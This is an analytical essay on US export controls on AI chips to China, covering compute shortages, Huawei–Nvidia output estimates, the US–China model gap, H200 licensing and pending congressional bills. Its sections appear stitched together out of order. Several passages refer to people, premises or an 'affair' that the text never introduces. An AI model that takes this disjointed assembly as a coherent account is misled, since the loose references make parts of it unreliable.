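Chinese developers have repeatedly named chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The company's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less computation than the leading closed models.

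In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his team used most of its supply just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less.

In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. That November Tencent said it would spend less on equipment than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. The two statements are compatible if Tencent had enough chips to train models but not to serve its customers.

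Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence of a chip shortage than their executives' statements, since blaming a shortage excuses a weaker model and may win help from the government. Chinese buyers paid almost six times the American price for servers with B300 chips, and technology companies reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs to offset a shortage. Companies would have had little reason to do either if they had enough computing power.

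The usual objection to this view is that Chinese models are efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, and many people concluded in January 2025 that developers no longer needed so many chips. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies use such savings to train better models. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, developers with 2,000 and 20,000 chips can do what used to take 4,000 and 40,000, so the second developer can still do ten times as much computation as the first.

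Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That forecast can be roughly checked for the first half of the year. Nvidia earned about $132 billion from data-centre products other than networking in the six months to July, and a B300, including its share of the server, costs about $69,000 in the United States. A B300 has a total processing performance of about 36,000 on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training.

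- Nvidia: $132 billion ÷ $69,000 = about 1.9 million chips, and 1.9 million × 36,000 = 68 billion
- Huawei: 572,000 × 12,800 = 7.3 billion

By this estimate, Huawei supplied about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The true figure is probably lower, because Nvidia receives less than the full server price and so must have sold more chips than estimated, and because some of Huawei's chips were probably weaker than the Ascend 910C assumed here. Either way, supporters of controls have good reason to say that China is short of computing power and can't soon make enough itself.

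### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate leaves out any stronger models that developers have not published.

A seven-month gap is surprisingly short given China's shortage of chips. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. At the lower rate, it doubles every six months, so a developer with half as much computing power as a rival would be about six months behind, all else being equal. With a tenth as much, it would be about 20 months behind.

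Several factors probably explain why the actual gap is shorter. Besides Huawei chips, Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips bought before the controls, rented abroad or smuggled. They can concentrate scarce chips on a few training runs, learn from published research and train their models on the output of American ones. Some of their own methods are also very efficient.

The gap is therefore a poor measure of whether the controls work. Opponents can point out that Chinese developers are only months behind after four years of controls, and supporters can answer that many of those developers trained their models on American chips. In September Pao reported that US officials also wanted to raise the copying of American models in talks with Beijing. Tighter chip controls wouldn't stop Chinese developers from catching up that way.

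The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much H200 sales could narrow the lead. The Associated Press reported that, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. In August, Nvidia had described its own H200 licences as small, so AMD may hold most of these approvals.

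- If all were H200s: 880,000 × 15,832 = 13.9 billion, almost as much as Huawei would supply in a year at its rate in early 2026 (14.6 billion)
- Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter, or perhaps 80,000 H200s: 80,000 × 15,832 = 1.3 billion, about 9% of Huawei's yearly supply

Nearly doubling the supply would amount to almost six months of progress, while adding 9% would amount to about three weeks. These figures overstate the effect on China as a whole because they leave out its existing Nvidia chips. They may understate the effect on training, because Huawei's chips are harder to use for it. The approved sales, unlike the chips Nvidia sold in that quarter, could thus have removed much of the American lead.

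### The problem with selling only older chips

Beijing's handling of the H200 exposes a weakness in the middle position, which was that an older American chip could compete with Huawei without helping China much at the frontier. Beijing reserved its limited H200 permissions for training, where American chips help its developers most, and kept the chips out of the uses where they compete most with Huawei.

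Supporters of such sales can still argue that the H200 is well behind Nvidia's latest designs. The US terms also cap China's total at half of what US customers receive and give the US government a quarter of the sales' value. Chinese researchers who train on H200s continue to use Nvidia's CUDA software, so Huang's third premise has some support.

How the United States benefits from this dependence is less clear. The United States can use it as leverage only if it is willing to stop supplying the chips, and the risk of a cutoff gives Beijing a strong reason to replace them. Chinese developers have also kept buying and renting Nvidia hardware even under tight controls, so at least some of the dependence would exist without licensed sales.

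Licensed chips may also reach the military. The Pentagon has linked some approved buyers to the Chinese armed forces, according to the Associated Press. Procurement notices seen by the news agency AFP show that a university with ties to China's defence establishment bought H200s through a third party in September and October 2026. Those chips may have come from the grey market, which would be evidence of poor enforcement rather than of a licensed company breaking its promise.

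Poor enforcement is also a problem for supporters of a complete ban. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales" in May 2025. But *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang told senators in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Still, the prices in Shenzhen suggest that the controls keep the best chips scarce. A poorly enforced ban that makes chips cost almost six times as much reduces China's computing power, even though smugglers profit from it.

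### What follows from the May ban

The reported ban on the RTX 5090D V2 seems to support both sides. Opponents of the controls can argue that Washington drove China away, because China lost patience with weakened products and unreliable supplies. Supporters can answer that Beijing refused even a graphics card that Washington allowed, so it will replace Nvidia whatever the United States sells. Tom's Hardware wrote in its report on the ban that both sides had valid points and that it would take years or decades to know who was right. But parts of each argument can already be tested.

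The controls may well have contributed to the ban. Without them, Nvidia would have had no reason to make the V2, and Beijing would have had less reason to worry about its supply of chips. But Chinese officials might not have welcomed the full RTX 5090 either, because it is better for AI and so competes more strongly with Chinese chips. Customs had apparently already listed the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened for China.

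Relaxing the controls would not necessarily bring China back as a customer. Washington had been relaxing them for ten months when Chinese customs reportedly banned the card. Nvidia's supporters could argue, perhaps correctly, that trust takes longer than that to recover. But that argument weakens their case for selling now, because a customer that has already decided to leave will use the chips while it builds a replacement.

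Beijing appears to want to replace Nvidia wherever Chinese chips are good enough and to import what it still needs in the meantime. It let in some H200s within about three months of the ban, and the RTX 5080 stayed on sale throughout. The opposite inference, that Beijing will replace Nvidia whatever happens, therefore also goes too far.

This narrower claim weakens Nvidia's argument more than it weakens the case for controls. If Beijing decides which American chips compete with Huawei, Washington can't use sales to slow Huawei down. But Beijing's limits also kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, which reduced the danger that supporters of controls had warned about. The United States can't count on this continuing, since Chinese officials could approve far more chips if domestic production fell short.

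The ban adds little to the evidence from the H20 and H200. Both sides expected Beijing to restrict Nvidia's products as Chinese chips improved, so another restriction doesn't favour either explanation. The press report of the ban also gives no official motive, and if Colorful was right that China had made no such decision, there was no ban to explain.

Beijing's behaviour after Huawei releases the Ascend 960 in 2027 would be a better test. If officials then refuse H200s for training too, they were importing the chips only as a stopgap. If they keep admitting H200s even though the 960 is available in large numbers, Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's chips in a way that Beijing can't easily change. Neither result would mean much unless Nvidia had resumed shipments.

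### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers who want tighter controls have mostly tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure in that bill is hard to stop, because a president who objects to it has to veto the whole bill.

The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China, failed in 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The January 2026 licensing rule keeps part of this requirement, since Nvidia has to certify that American customers have enough H200s.

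In July 2026 WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had got the new AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill. Two other measures joined it. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions' sections on Asia in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

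| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first claim on advanced chips | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block other licences | Planned for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Planned for the defence bill |
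| MATCH Act | Limits on foreign chipmaking machines and their servicing | Planned for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on renting chips through the cloud | Passed the House in January 2026; still pending in November |

The AI Overwatch Act would write much of the middle position into law, since it would ban Blackwell-class chips but leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing. If Trump signed it at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. By then Blackwell would be more than three years old, and chip makers could argue for selling it on the same grounds as the H200.

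The scope of a US export restriction on Blackwell-class chips depends on how Congress defines them. The RTX 5080 and the RTX Pro 5500 workstation card also use Blackwell designs. A threshold near the existing limit for graphics cards would still allow exports of the 5080, while a ban on the whole generation would block it even though China still allows its import.

The Remote Access Security Act's prospects are less certain because Commerce's November rule on overseas data centres already covers part of what the bill would do. The rule restricts chip shipments and also requires overseas data centres to get licences if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The stated penalty for not getting one is a restriction on future exports, whereas the bill would let Commerce control the rental of computing power itself. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act also contains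 language against remote access, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, so Congress could adopt the idea without passing the separate bill.

The Chip Security Act has the most direct connection to Chinese import policy. China's internet regulator cited American plans to track chips when it questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20, and a law requiring tracking would give it a better reason to refuse the chips. Tracking could also make licensed sales easier to defend in Washington, because officials could check whether a chip had moved.

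Nvidia argued publicly against built-in kill switches in 2025. But it privately told Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman behind the tracking requirements, that they were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use an Nvidia tool to verify their chips' location and identity. This would cover part of what the bill would require, though Nvidia rather than the government would set the requirement.

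Scott's support removed a major obstacle on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), more cautiously said that Scott had "signaled his support" for measures that committee lawmakers want in the bill. Politico's wording is safer because neither chamber had yet voted on a final text.

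Opponents mostly object to putting chip policy in a defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for a bill without such additions. According to the summary, that bill would protect American technology "without harming the AI chip industry". In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on the proposed controls, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

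Huang himself now says in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act has a similar purpose, and Banks asked him at the hearing why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill if it now agreed. Huang also wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but he didn't repeat his earlier call to open the Chinese market. He left the policy to the government and promised to comply.

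### Divisions in the administration

Officials publicly disagreed about enforcement in November. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not. Days later, Commerce announced its rule on overseas data centres and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to AsiaOne.

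The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* cites an Axios report that Lutnick was the only cabinet official resisting a crackdown on shipping restricted chips to Chinese companies through other countries. Trump described the dispute as one between someone who "wants to be friendly with China" and someone who wants "a blowup". He called both views acceptable and said he had no plans to replace Lutnick.

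An official can want both dialogue with Beijing and stricter checks on where chips go. Bessent, for example, criticised Commerce's enforcement but was also expected to lead the American side in the AI talks planned for September. Both parties in Congress are pressing for a tougher approach. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats had held a news conference on Trump's meeting with Xi that month.

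Supporters of US export controls argue that limiting China's access to advanced chips slows its development of AI and military technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% over the previous four years.

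The affair damaged the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, though it has no bearing on whether the policy is good. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had called his argument into question and that "the pendulum is swinging" towards tighter controls. In *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026), a Newsweek correspondent argued that the affair was really about controls that were too soft. Chorzempa also thought tighter restrictions had become more likely, both in Congress and at the White House.

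The administration next faces public questioning at a Senate hearing on 17 December. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, had asked Scott to question Lutnick, Bessent and the head of BIS together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Lutnick has promised to attend, but the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.
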